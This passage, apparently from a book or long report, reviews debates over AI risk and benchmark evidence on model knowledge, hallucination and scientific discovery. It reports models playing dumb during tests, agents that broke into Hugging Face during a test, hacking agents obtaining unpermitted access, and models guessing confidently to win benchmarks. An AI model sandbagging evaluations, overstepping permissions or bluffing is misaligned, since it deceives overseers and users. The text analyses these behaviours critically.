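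Three days after the letter came out, Gebru and her co-authors replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute she had founded after Google forced her out. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected that it focused on "powerful digital minds" and left out what companies were already doing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, synthetic media were spreading prejudice, and a few people were accumulating a great deal of power.

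The DAIR statement includes the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but also an argument about blame. If people believe there is a mind behind the text, they will trust it too much, and when it does damage they will blame the system rather than the people responsible. Suppose a welfare office uses a chatbot that wrongly tells a woman she cannot claim a benefit. Both the people who chose the chatbot and those who sold it could have tested it. The DAIR authors wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and to hold them accountable for what their products produce. They rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build, because the race to build larger models is a series of business decisions that regulation can change.

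Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging app, made the same argument against Hinton directly. After Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, she replied in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them, and that a handful of corporations decide what AI does and whom it serves. She also said Hinton had not supported colleagues whom Google punished for raising concerns. Even if fair, that criticism has no bearing on whether his warning is correct. A month later, Malay Mail (2023) reported that she put her hopes in privacy laws and organised labour because she thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI regulation.

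### Malicious users need only cheap, fluent text

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed "bad actors" two years before Hinton did, meaning people who want a lot of plausible text on a topic and do not care whether it is true. One example was an extremist group that fills its message boards with invented members, so that a newcomer feels surrounded by people who agree with him. The group's model would not need to understand politics, only to write passable posts for less than a human propagandist would charge.

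Bender and colleagues also saw that false answers can be useful to someone who knows they may be false. A user looking for what they call "dangerous knowledge" (their example is tax avoidance) might treat a model's answer as clues about what was in its training data, then use those clues to improve an ordinary search. This uplift is weak and depends on the user being able to follow up the clues, but it doesn't require the model to understand what it says.

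Software can also cause harm without a malicious user, because it does not understand the text it processes. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, which said "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

The paper never claimed that a system without understanding is harmless. Its authors and allies introduced that idea later, when discussing loss of control. The DAIR statement calls powerful digital minds "imaginary" without elaborating. Asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, Whittaker said there was no evidence of "the spark of consciousness" in large models, and that "we can still unplug the servers". Both answers seem to assume that only an AI with a mind could do serious damage that its owner did not choose.

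The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she criticised the pause letter, is hard to reconcile with that assumption. The agents' commands worked, and it made no difference to Hugging Face whether the model knew what they meant. Whittaker was right that people can unplug servers, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own machines will not want to unplug them.

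Her argument about companies holds up much better in this case. OpenAI built the agents, connected them to tools and ran them, so a regulator would know whom to question. Whittaker had warned about agents in March 2025, at a conference in Austin, without attributing minds to them. She said that an agent that books concert tickets and tells your friends needs access to your browser, bank card, calendar and messages, which makes it a serious threat to privacy and security. This position seems stronger than her 2023 answer, since on this view a mindless system can be dangerous because of what a company has connected it to.

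Bender continues to attack the idea of AI itself. Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR* (2026) quotes her 2025 book with Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, which calls AI "a marketing term" that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. They may well be right about the term, but a particular product sold as AI could still be powerful, just as chlorine is dangerous even though "chemicals" is a vague word.

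### LeCun's and Marcus's technical doubts

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has no general objection to neural networks, having helped to invent them. He doubts that language models can reach human intelligence. One of his arguments, from 2023, starts from the fact that they write one word at a time. Suppose that each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. Then the probability that an answer of *n* words is still on course at the end is:

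*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each word has a one in a thousand chance of taking an answer off course, an answer of 1,000 words stays on course about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 5,000 words less than 1 per cent of the time. So the model should be more likely to fail at longer tasks.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful. A model may well recover from a mistake, as when an agent runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the code. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They were unimpressed by much of it, because the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. They still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for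 very long periods without getting stuck. Such long runs should be almost impossible if LeCun's assumptions hold.

LeCun also argues that most of what people and animals know about the world, such as how a cat judges a jump, was never written down. This is a better argument, but chatbots' lack of such knowledge offers little protection against fraud and hacking, which consist largely of text and code. It should protect us more against attacks that require physical work.

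LeCun called the idea of machines taking over "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023 and said that people who fear it are projecting human nature onto machines. He argues that evolution gave humans a desire to dominate and that nobody has to build one into a machine. But the sub-goal argument does not depend on that desire.

Marcus has argued with Hinton for years about whether language models understand what they write. In a talk in Toronto, Hinton defended them by saying that people make things up too, and used Marcus as his example. Marcus called the attack misguided in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. I think he was right, because two things can make the same mistake for different reasons. But Marcus has overstated his own case. According to TraeAI's *Geoffrey Hinton's Response to Gary Marcus*, Hinton quoted him on 11 May 2026 as having written that a model "gloms on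 to different clusters of text. That is all." Hinton called it stupid to say that models just regurgitate their training data. "That is all" is hard to defend if a model can write a working program that nobody has written before.

Three weeks later the two men disagreed about whether AI systems are beings. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, Hinton says that there can be non-biological "other beings like us", and that people resist the idea because they want to be special. Chatbots sometimes play dumb when researchers test them, which he takes as a sign of self-awareness.

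Marcus's answer, "interactive fiction", is quite a good description of a chatbot if taken literally. The model writes the lines of a character, the helpful assistant, and the user writes the other half of the dialogue. On that reading, a chatbot that talks about its fear of death is no more afraid than Hamlet is. But when a model is part of an agent, software carries out what the character "says", so a crime in the fiction can become a real one. Similarly, a model that played dumb would mislead the people testing it whether or not it was conscious.

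Marcus thinks AI that lacks understanding can still be dangerous. He signed the pause letter, and in 2023 he argued that the near-term danger came from mediocre AI that is unreliable and widely available. The "Stochastic Parrots" paper had made a similar point about extremists, although its authors rejected the letter.

### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be slow even if the models improve quickly. A laboratory may invent a better model in months, but somebody then has to turn it into a useful product (they call this innovation), and people and organisations have to change how they work to use it (diffusion). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial.

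Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis that the doctor had already made. After a few such experiences, a hospital has good reason to adopt new tools slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and most still used decades-old statistical methods.

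Organisations are slow to adopt new technology even when nobody's life is at stake. Electric motors brought factories little gain for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and change how they hired and trained workers. Progress is also slower when an AI has to learn in the real world. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, took only hours of playing against itself to become better than any human, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades because it was too dangerous to let them learn by crashing.

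Headline figures can overstate how much people use AI. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is between 12 minutes and an hour and 24 minutes for the average worker.

Critics accept much of this history but doubt that it applies to AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from a group that forecasts rapid progress, disputes both the slow diffusion of advanced AI and the "speed limits" on its development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a dynamo, which could not redesign the factory around itself, might adapt to an organisation and solve the problems that delay its own adoption. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that effects may start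 gradually but not stay gradual. People have taken up AI unusually fast, while the economy as a whole shows no clear effect. These data do not yet settle the matter, because they are consistent with both slow diffusion and the early years of a change that comes all at once later.

### Capability and power

In an essay that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" hides a distinction between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task. Power is the ability to change the world. A highly capable system with no internet connection and no money has very little power, while a crude program that controls the gates of a dam has a lot. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions.

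On this view, the term "superintelligence" conflates how capable AI is with how much power it has. Even if nobody can stop AI from becoming more capable, people can still limit its power by restricting its permissions, checking its work and keeping certain decisions for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) therefore argues that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and gives less weight to the speed of development.

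I find the distinction useful, but hacking fits it poorly. A system that is good at finding software flaws can obtain permissions that nobody gave it, so here capability is a means of getting power. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had deployed them. If a test counts as deployment, then so does much of development, and the speed of development matters again. Limits on permissions also don't help against malicious users, who will willingly give an agent all the access it can use.

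### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would counter malicious users by protecting the things they attack. They do not expect any model to refuse every harmful request, because many requests are harmful only in context. A message asking customers to confirm an appointment may come from a dentist or from a thief who has copied the dentist's logo, and the model writing it lacks the information to distinguish them. Giving the model much more information about its users would create a store of personal data for other thieves to steal. So they would stop the scam later, with email filters, browser warnings and bank checks on unusual payments. They still support training models to refuse harmful requests, which hinders casual offenders.

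In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on 21 May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for what they call resilience. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Security engineers have also dealt with superhuman tools before. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have long outperformed any unaided person, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on the steps an attacker must still take after getting the information, and would have companies that make synthetic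 DNA screen their orders more carefully.

Kapoor and Narayanan differ greatly from Gebru and Bender on who should be held responsible. The DAIR statement calls for builders to be accountable for what their products produce. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions on releasing models partly because these burden the companies that made a tool rather than the people who misused it. They do favour transparency and independent audits, and a review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument leaves room for laws against the harms AI does now. But defences against misuse, such as better email filters, will not satisfy someone who thinks the products themselves exploit workers and spread prejudice.

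### Attackers adopt new tools faster than hospitals do

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their May essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of jobs and the economy but finds AI's risks abnormal because new abilities can surprise even the developers. They conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A thief doesn't have to satisfy a compliance department or protect patients, and can use a tool that fails nine times out of ten by trying it on more victims. They therefore base their argument about misuse on whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more, not on slow adoption.

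But diffusion still matters, because defenders have to adopt new technology too. A hospital must find the money for better security, test it on machines that keep people alive, and train its staff. The 2025 essay describes these kinds of delay well. If diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, their best argument for calm about employment is also a reason to worry about misuse, because the delays slow the hospital much more than the thief.

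Kapoor and Narayanan know that the transition may go badly. They write that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies "will be at real risk", and recall that in the early internet 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate and somebody to pay. They reply that restrictions would delay the danger by only a few months and would leave everyone exposed when they failed. That is a strong objection to relying on restrictions alone, but a few months could be very valuable to a software company with a serious flaw to repair. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

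## Whether language models know more than the people who use them

Nobody can check Hinton's claim that GPT-4 knew hundreds or thousands of times more than a person, because nobody can count the facts in a network's weights. Researchers have instead given models exams. They have also tested models on unsolved problems, because a model could memorize every textbook without being able to add new knowledge.

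### Exams written by specialists

Ordinary exams soon became too easy for the leading models, which by early 2025 scored over 90 per cent on MMLU, a popular test of academic subjects (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Two harder exams have since become standard.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Specialists wrote them to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the right field. The outsiders could use the whole web and spent over half an hour on the average question. Guessing would have earned them 25 per cent. The doctoral group's score rises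 to 74 per cent after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, lists a score of 96.0 per cent for the company's new model. The five other models with scores in its table all got between 92 and 96 per cent.

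Guessing inflates the low scores more than the high ones. If someone knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random for the rest, the expected score *s* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which means that

*k* = (4*s* − 1) / 3

By this formula, the outsiders knew about 12 per cent of the answers, compared with 19 per cent for GPT-4, 53 per cent for the experts and 95 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The formula is crude, because people can often rule out an option or two, but it shows that half an hour of searching did little to help clever outsiders.

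The comparison with experts is less secure. Their 65 per cent is for all 448 questions, and the Diamond subset leaves out those that the checking experts got wrong, presumably including many of the flawed ones. A new group of experts would probably score higher than 65 per cent on Diamond. To match the model, though, each could miss no more than about eight of the 198 questions, which span biology, physics and chemistry.

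Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects, over a hundred in all. Nearly 1,000 people, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees, from over 500 institutions wrote the questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 are closed, according to recent research on how medieval scholars pronounced Hebrew.

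Phan and colleagues first tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve these questions, and in a second round organisers and reviewers chose the final 2,500. Each has one short answer that a computer can check.

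The first scores were very low. GPT-4o got 2.7 per cent and o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, got 8.0 per cent. The highest score was o3-mini's 13.4 per cent, on only the questions without pictures. Phan and colleagues noted that the scores were low partly by design, since they had removed questions that models could already answer, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's table listed GPT-6 Astra at 57.2 per cent and a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 65.0 per cent. These figures are probably honest, since OpenAI had little reason to invent results that put its own model behind a rival's.

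The 2026 scores are not quite comparable with the early ones, though, because they are for models with tools. These normally include web search, so the scores partly measure how well a model finds answers that it does not hold in its weights. The questions have also been public since 2025, so a model may have been trained on some of them or found a discussion of them online. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions to detect such cases. These differences may account for some of the rise from 8 to 65 per cent, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

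Phan and colleagues write that a perfect score on the exam would demonstrate expert performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. The people who wrote the questions had already decided what to ask, included the information needed to answer, and made sure that an answer exists. A doctor seeing a patient with a vague pain has none of this help. Contributors also had to avoid anything related to weapons of mass destruction, so the exam tests little of the knowledge that worries people most, which separate tests cover.

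### Errors and misplaced confidence

A person who gets 65 per cent in an exam usually has some idea which answers were guesses. If she marks the doubtful ones, her answers are much more useful to anyone who relies on them than if she gives them all with equal confidence. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model that assigns 50 per cent confidence to each of a hundred answers will get about 50 of them right.

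Phan and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100 per cent. They measured the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, using an average that gives large gaps extra weight. This average ranged from 73 to 89 percentage points across the models. For o1 it was 83, the same as for a model that claimed to be 91 per cent sure of every answer and was right 8 per cent of the time.

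These numbers are terrible, but they exaggerate the problem, because Humanity's Last Exam more or less kept only the questions that models got wrong. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that it is right nine times out of ten when it gives 90 per cent confidence. A test made up only of the questions it got wrong would still show 90 per cent confidence, but no correct answers. The result is good evidence that models give high confidence on questions that are beyond them, but a poor guide to how often they are overconfident in ordinary use.

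The figures for ordinary use come mostly from the companies. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports a test that OpenAI ran on real ChatGPT requests with the names removed. With GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, 6.2 per cent of responses contained at least one error, down from 8.8 per cent with the previous model. If errors are independent, someone who makes ten such requests has a 47 per cent chance of getting at least one flawed response. The rate for most users may have been higher, since OpenAI ran the test with web search on and reasoning at its maximum. OpenAI also used other AI models to check for errors, and they may have missed some or flagged correct responses.

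OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which the rate fell to 4.2 per cent from 12.2 per cent for the previous model. The accompanying text suggests that the benchmark covers misleading claims by the model about its own capabilities, such as saying that it can do something it can't. The lower rate is therefore not evidence that the model makes fewer errors about facts such as birthdays or drug doses.

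Other tests measure how often a model gets the same question right over repeated attempts. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports. A model with a 91 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get about the same result, because 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.62, though in practice some questions are surely much harder than others. On more than a third of the questions, someone who asked only once could have received a wrong answer from one of the best models in the world, and nothing in the result indicates that the wrong answers looked any different from the right ones.

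### Why guessing pays

Language models tend to guess confidently when they could say that they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this tendency to both stages of training. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

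In the first stage, a network learns to imitate a vast amount of text. Spelling follows patterns, so the network learns to spell. Birthdays follow none, and a model that has not met a particular birthday often enough cannot work it out from the others. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks: producing true statements, and sorting statements into true and false. A model that produces statements can also sort them, because one can count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. If the sorting then goes badly, the model must also be giving a good deal of probability to falsehoods. On a test in which half the statements are true and half are false,

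(rate of false statements produced) ≥ about 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes)

The "about" covers two corrections. The first is small when there are far more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The second is small when the model is well calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues argue is normal after this first stage. An earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala follows as a special case. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

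A model could avoid this by admitting ignorance, and the second stage of training, in which companies turn the model into a helpful assistant, should teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues think this training often fails because of how people grade models. They looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. One gave partial credit for "I don't know". The other nine gave none, the same as for a wrong answer, so on those a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Companies compete on these scores, so they end up selecting for models that guess.

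Their remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to take marks off for errors. The examiner chooses a confidence level *t* and announces that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

if it answers. This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.5 an error costs 1 point, at 0.9 it costs 9, and at 0.75 it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80 per cent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60 per cent sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should admit that it doesn't know.

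Suppose a model takes a 100-question exam. It is certain of 60 answers, all of them correct, and has a 30 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

| Grading | It guesses the other 40 | It says "I don't know" to the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors cost nothing | 60 + 12 = 72 | 60 |
| Errors cost 3 points | 60 + 12 − (28 × 3) = −12 | 60 |

Under the usual grading, the bluffing model scores 20 per cent higher than the honest one, so it appears more knowledgeable. With the penalty, it would have scored higher if it had stopped answering after question 60.

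The theory seems right, but it may understate developers' responsibility. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company can penalise errors in its own training whatever the public leaderboards reward. The remedy assumes that a model can usefully estimate how likely its answers are to be right. That is reasonable, since Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activity carried information about whether their answers were right. But a model that assigns 90 per cent confidence to a false answer will still give it under all but the harshest of these penalties.

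Other changes reduce errors without changing how answers are graded. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. Web search also helps, although a model may still guess when the search finds nothing. Some newer tests do penalize errors. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that IBTimes UK describes, one material factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the main score for a whole piece of work to zero, which is closer to how a judge would treat it.

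### Mathematics with a known answer, and without

Reasoning is easiest to test in mathematics, because one can usually tell whether an argument holds. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, runs a benchmark called FrontierMath. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved six of 48 problems, or 13 per cent, and eight across two runs combined. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the benchmark.

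Inside knowledge of FrontierMath cannot explain most of the rise in scores. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, while Epoch held back the other 20. But Anthropic, which did not fund the benchmark or have that access, came close to OpenAI's score in the same table, with 87.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.

Somebody already knows the answers to the Tier 4 problems, as with the exams, so Epoch built a second benchmark from unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. As Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains, 652 of the 1,217 were still open. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve some of these, while others had attracted so little interest that a modest effort might settle them. Bloom therefore chose 68 that he thought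 both important and difficult. Epoch let each model try every problem once, without internet access, and ended the attempt when it had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. The model had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It refuted one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and the total rose to five at a cost of over $220,000. It solved the original two in all ten of its attempts at them, and the other three only sometimes. It failed all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. This pattern suggests that the model could solve a few of the problems but was far from solving most of the rest, and that luck played a fairly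 small part.

Two out of 68 would be a low score on an exam, but it is very high given that mathematicians had had about thirty years or more to solve each problem. Having to write proofs in Lean also put the models at a disadvantage. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its proof ran to 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because nobody had yet put into Lean a deep theorem that the proof used. A model might have found a correct argument, but the money ran out before it could finish translating the argument into Lean.

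The low score was also soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the set, counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, and says many were solved at once that month, when OpenAI released over 700 proofs. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. It also doesn't show what share of attempts succeed, because OpenAI published proofs but no record of its failures. Even so, solving a quarter of a list of hard problems in about two months is extraordinary, and it would be a mistake to keep quoting the 3 per cent as the limit of what AI can do.

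Ordinary mathematicians seem to be using AI more. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25 per cent of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the increase may come from a greater willingness to disclose AI use, but four months is a short time for disclosure habits to change that much.

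A model that is skilled in one field may not be as skilled in another. Epoch's overall ratings put GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Mistakes also matter less in mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects every false proof and the model can try again. Few other subjects have such a reliable check.

### Puzzles without instructions

A model can do well in mathematics partly because it has read so much of it. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests systems on tasks where that reading doesn't help. It puts a system into small, abstract worlds with unfamiliar rules and measures how efficiently it learns to cope, compared with people.

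Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on this test with a standard harness, neutral between companies, and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own software. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its moves and manages what it can remember. OpenAI says the second harness changes two settings to match real-world use better and does not target the test.

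The score from the standard harness is fairer for comparing models. Even this lower score, 62.7 per cent, is about twice the 30.2 per cent that OpenAI's table gives for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from the same summer. The higher score is better evidence of what a customer could achieve with everything the company sells. The 37-point gap between the two scores also means that part of what people call a model's intelligence lies in the software around it, which somebody can improve without training a new model.

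According to Live Science, GPT-6 Astra took on average about half as many actions per level as people did. That counts against the old objection that language models can only repeat variations on what they have read. But the ARC Prize organisers denied that this amounts to general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Actions in a hospital or a court have less predictable effects.

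### The disputed enzyme discovery

Insight is harder to test than knowledge or reasoning, because whoever writes a test question has already decided what matters in it. The best evidence of insight would be a real discovery. Anthropic announced one on 23 September 2026, and the dispute that followed shows how hard it is to establish that a discovery is a machine's own.

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 of these enzymes, which were narrowed to a shortlist of 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial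 system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic said that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months to do this analysis, and that its own scientists had given only high-level direction.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its work, but it had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and he said it had shared its key findings with Claude in the process. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raised the possibility that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew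 of no earlier publication describing the system.

The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims credit only for noticing the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found the pattern more than a year before. There is no established evidence that his work reached the model, and two groups studying the same viruses may well notice the same pattern.

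If Anthropic's account is right, agents recognised in a day something that specialists had thought worth years of study. That would be a modest but real case of insight, since nobody had told them which oddity to look for. But if Mestre's suspicion is right, the agents may have found something the model had in some sense already read, and the episode would show knowledge rather than insight. Anthropic has not disclosed its exact prompts, and publishing them with the agents' full records would help settle the question. It could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group made its discovery, although a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

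Even in the favourable account, people chose the family of enzymes and did the laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and finding out can take years. No journal had reviewed the research, and Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary.

The Irish Times mentions a similar complaint from a mathematician who had been using OpenAI's models to work on a problem that OpenAI then claimed to have solved. Such disputes will probably become common, because the people best able to make a discovery are also the most likely to discuss it with a chatbot.

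### Agents with a research question of their own

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research ability without waiting for a discovery. They took two good papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not published, so no model could have read the answers. They gave AI agents each paper's central question, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the agents' work.

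The agents did all the engineering without human help and could build and run experiments for days. But they made no substantial progress on either question, and the original researchers rejected both results. It seems they could carry out experiments but struggled to choose informative ones.

Two papers are a very small sample. The judges also knew which agents' work they were grading and had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been slow to recognise a good approach that differed from theirs. A blind comparison with a new human team would be fairer, though expensive. Still, the failure is more informative than another exam score, because exams don't test the ability to choose an approach.

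The study dates from July 2026, and models have improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of carrying out scientific work on a computer, compared with 22.4 per cent for its previous model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a further nine points for the November version, and a record on another test in which models run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. These gains are in work that the July agents could already do fairly well, or on problems that someone has set for the models. Models may also have become better at choosing a good question, but no one has yet repeated the July test to find out.

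### Typical users, specialists and the best specialists

Hinton's claim was about "a person", and whether it is true depends a good deal on which person. Compared with a typical user, models hold far more academic knowledge and are much better at drawing conclusions from it in any subject that can be tested in writing. The GPQA outsiders were cleverer than most users and could search the whole web, but they still knew only about one answer in eight. A typical user does have knowledge of his own circumstances that the model lacks, such as which pills he took this morning. Whether he can make good use of the model's knowledge is a separate question.

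The best models have broader knowledge than a specialist, but the two are more closely matched within the specialist's own field. Models now do at least as well as people with doctorates on questions like those in GPQA, but the best of them miss about a third of Humanity's Last Exam, where each question came from someone who knew the answer. Experts are therefore still worth consulting on narrow topics. On present evidence, their clearest advantage over models is that they are likely to say when a question falls outside their subject.

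The best specialists have lost their lead over AI in one area, well-posed mathematical problems, where AI has settled questions that no one had been able to answer. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reasonably treats these results as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Most problems on Bloom's list nevertheless remained unsolved by either people or AI at the end of October. In laboratory science the best specialists are still ahead, because someone has to find out whether a promising pattern means anything. They also seem to be ahead at deciding what is worth investigating, but the evidence for that is two papers and one disputed enzyme, and it would be unwise to rely on it for long.

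## What happens when people cannot check what a model tells them

A model's knowledge helps a person only if the relevant part comes up in the conversation and the person recognises that it is right. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which this usually didn't happen.

### Ten medical scenarios

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios drawn from a set of ten. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a terrible headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions.

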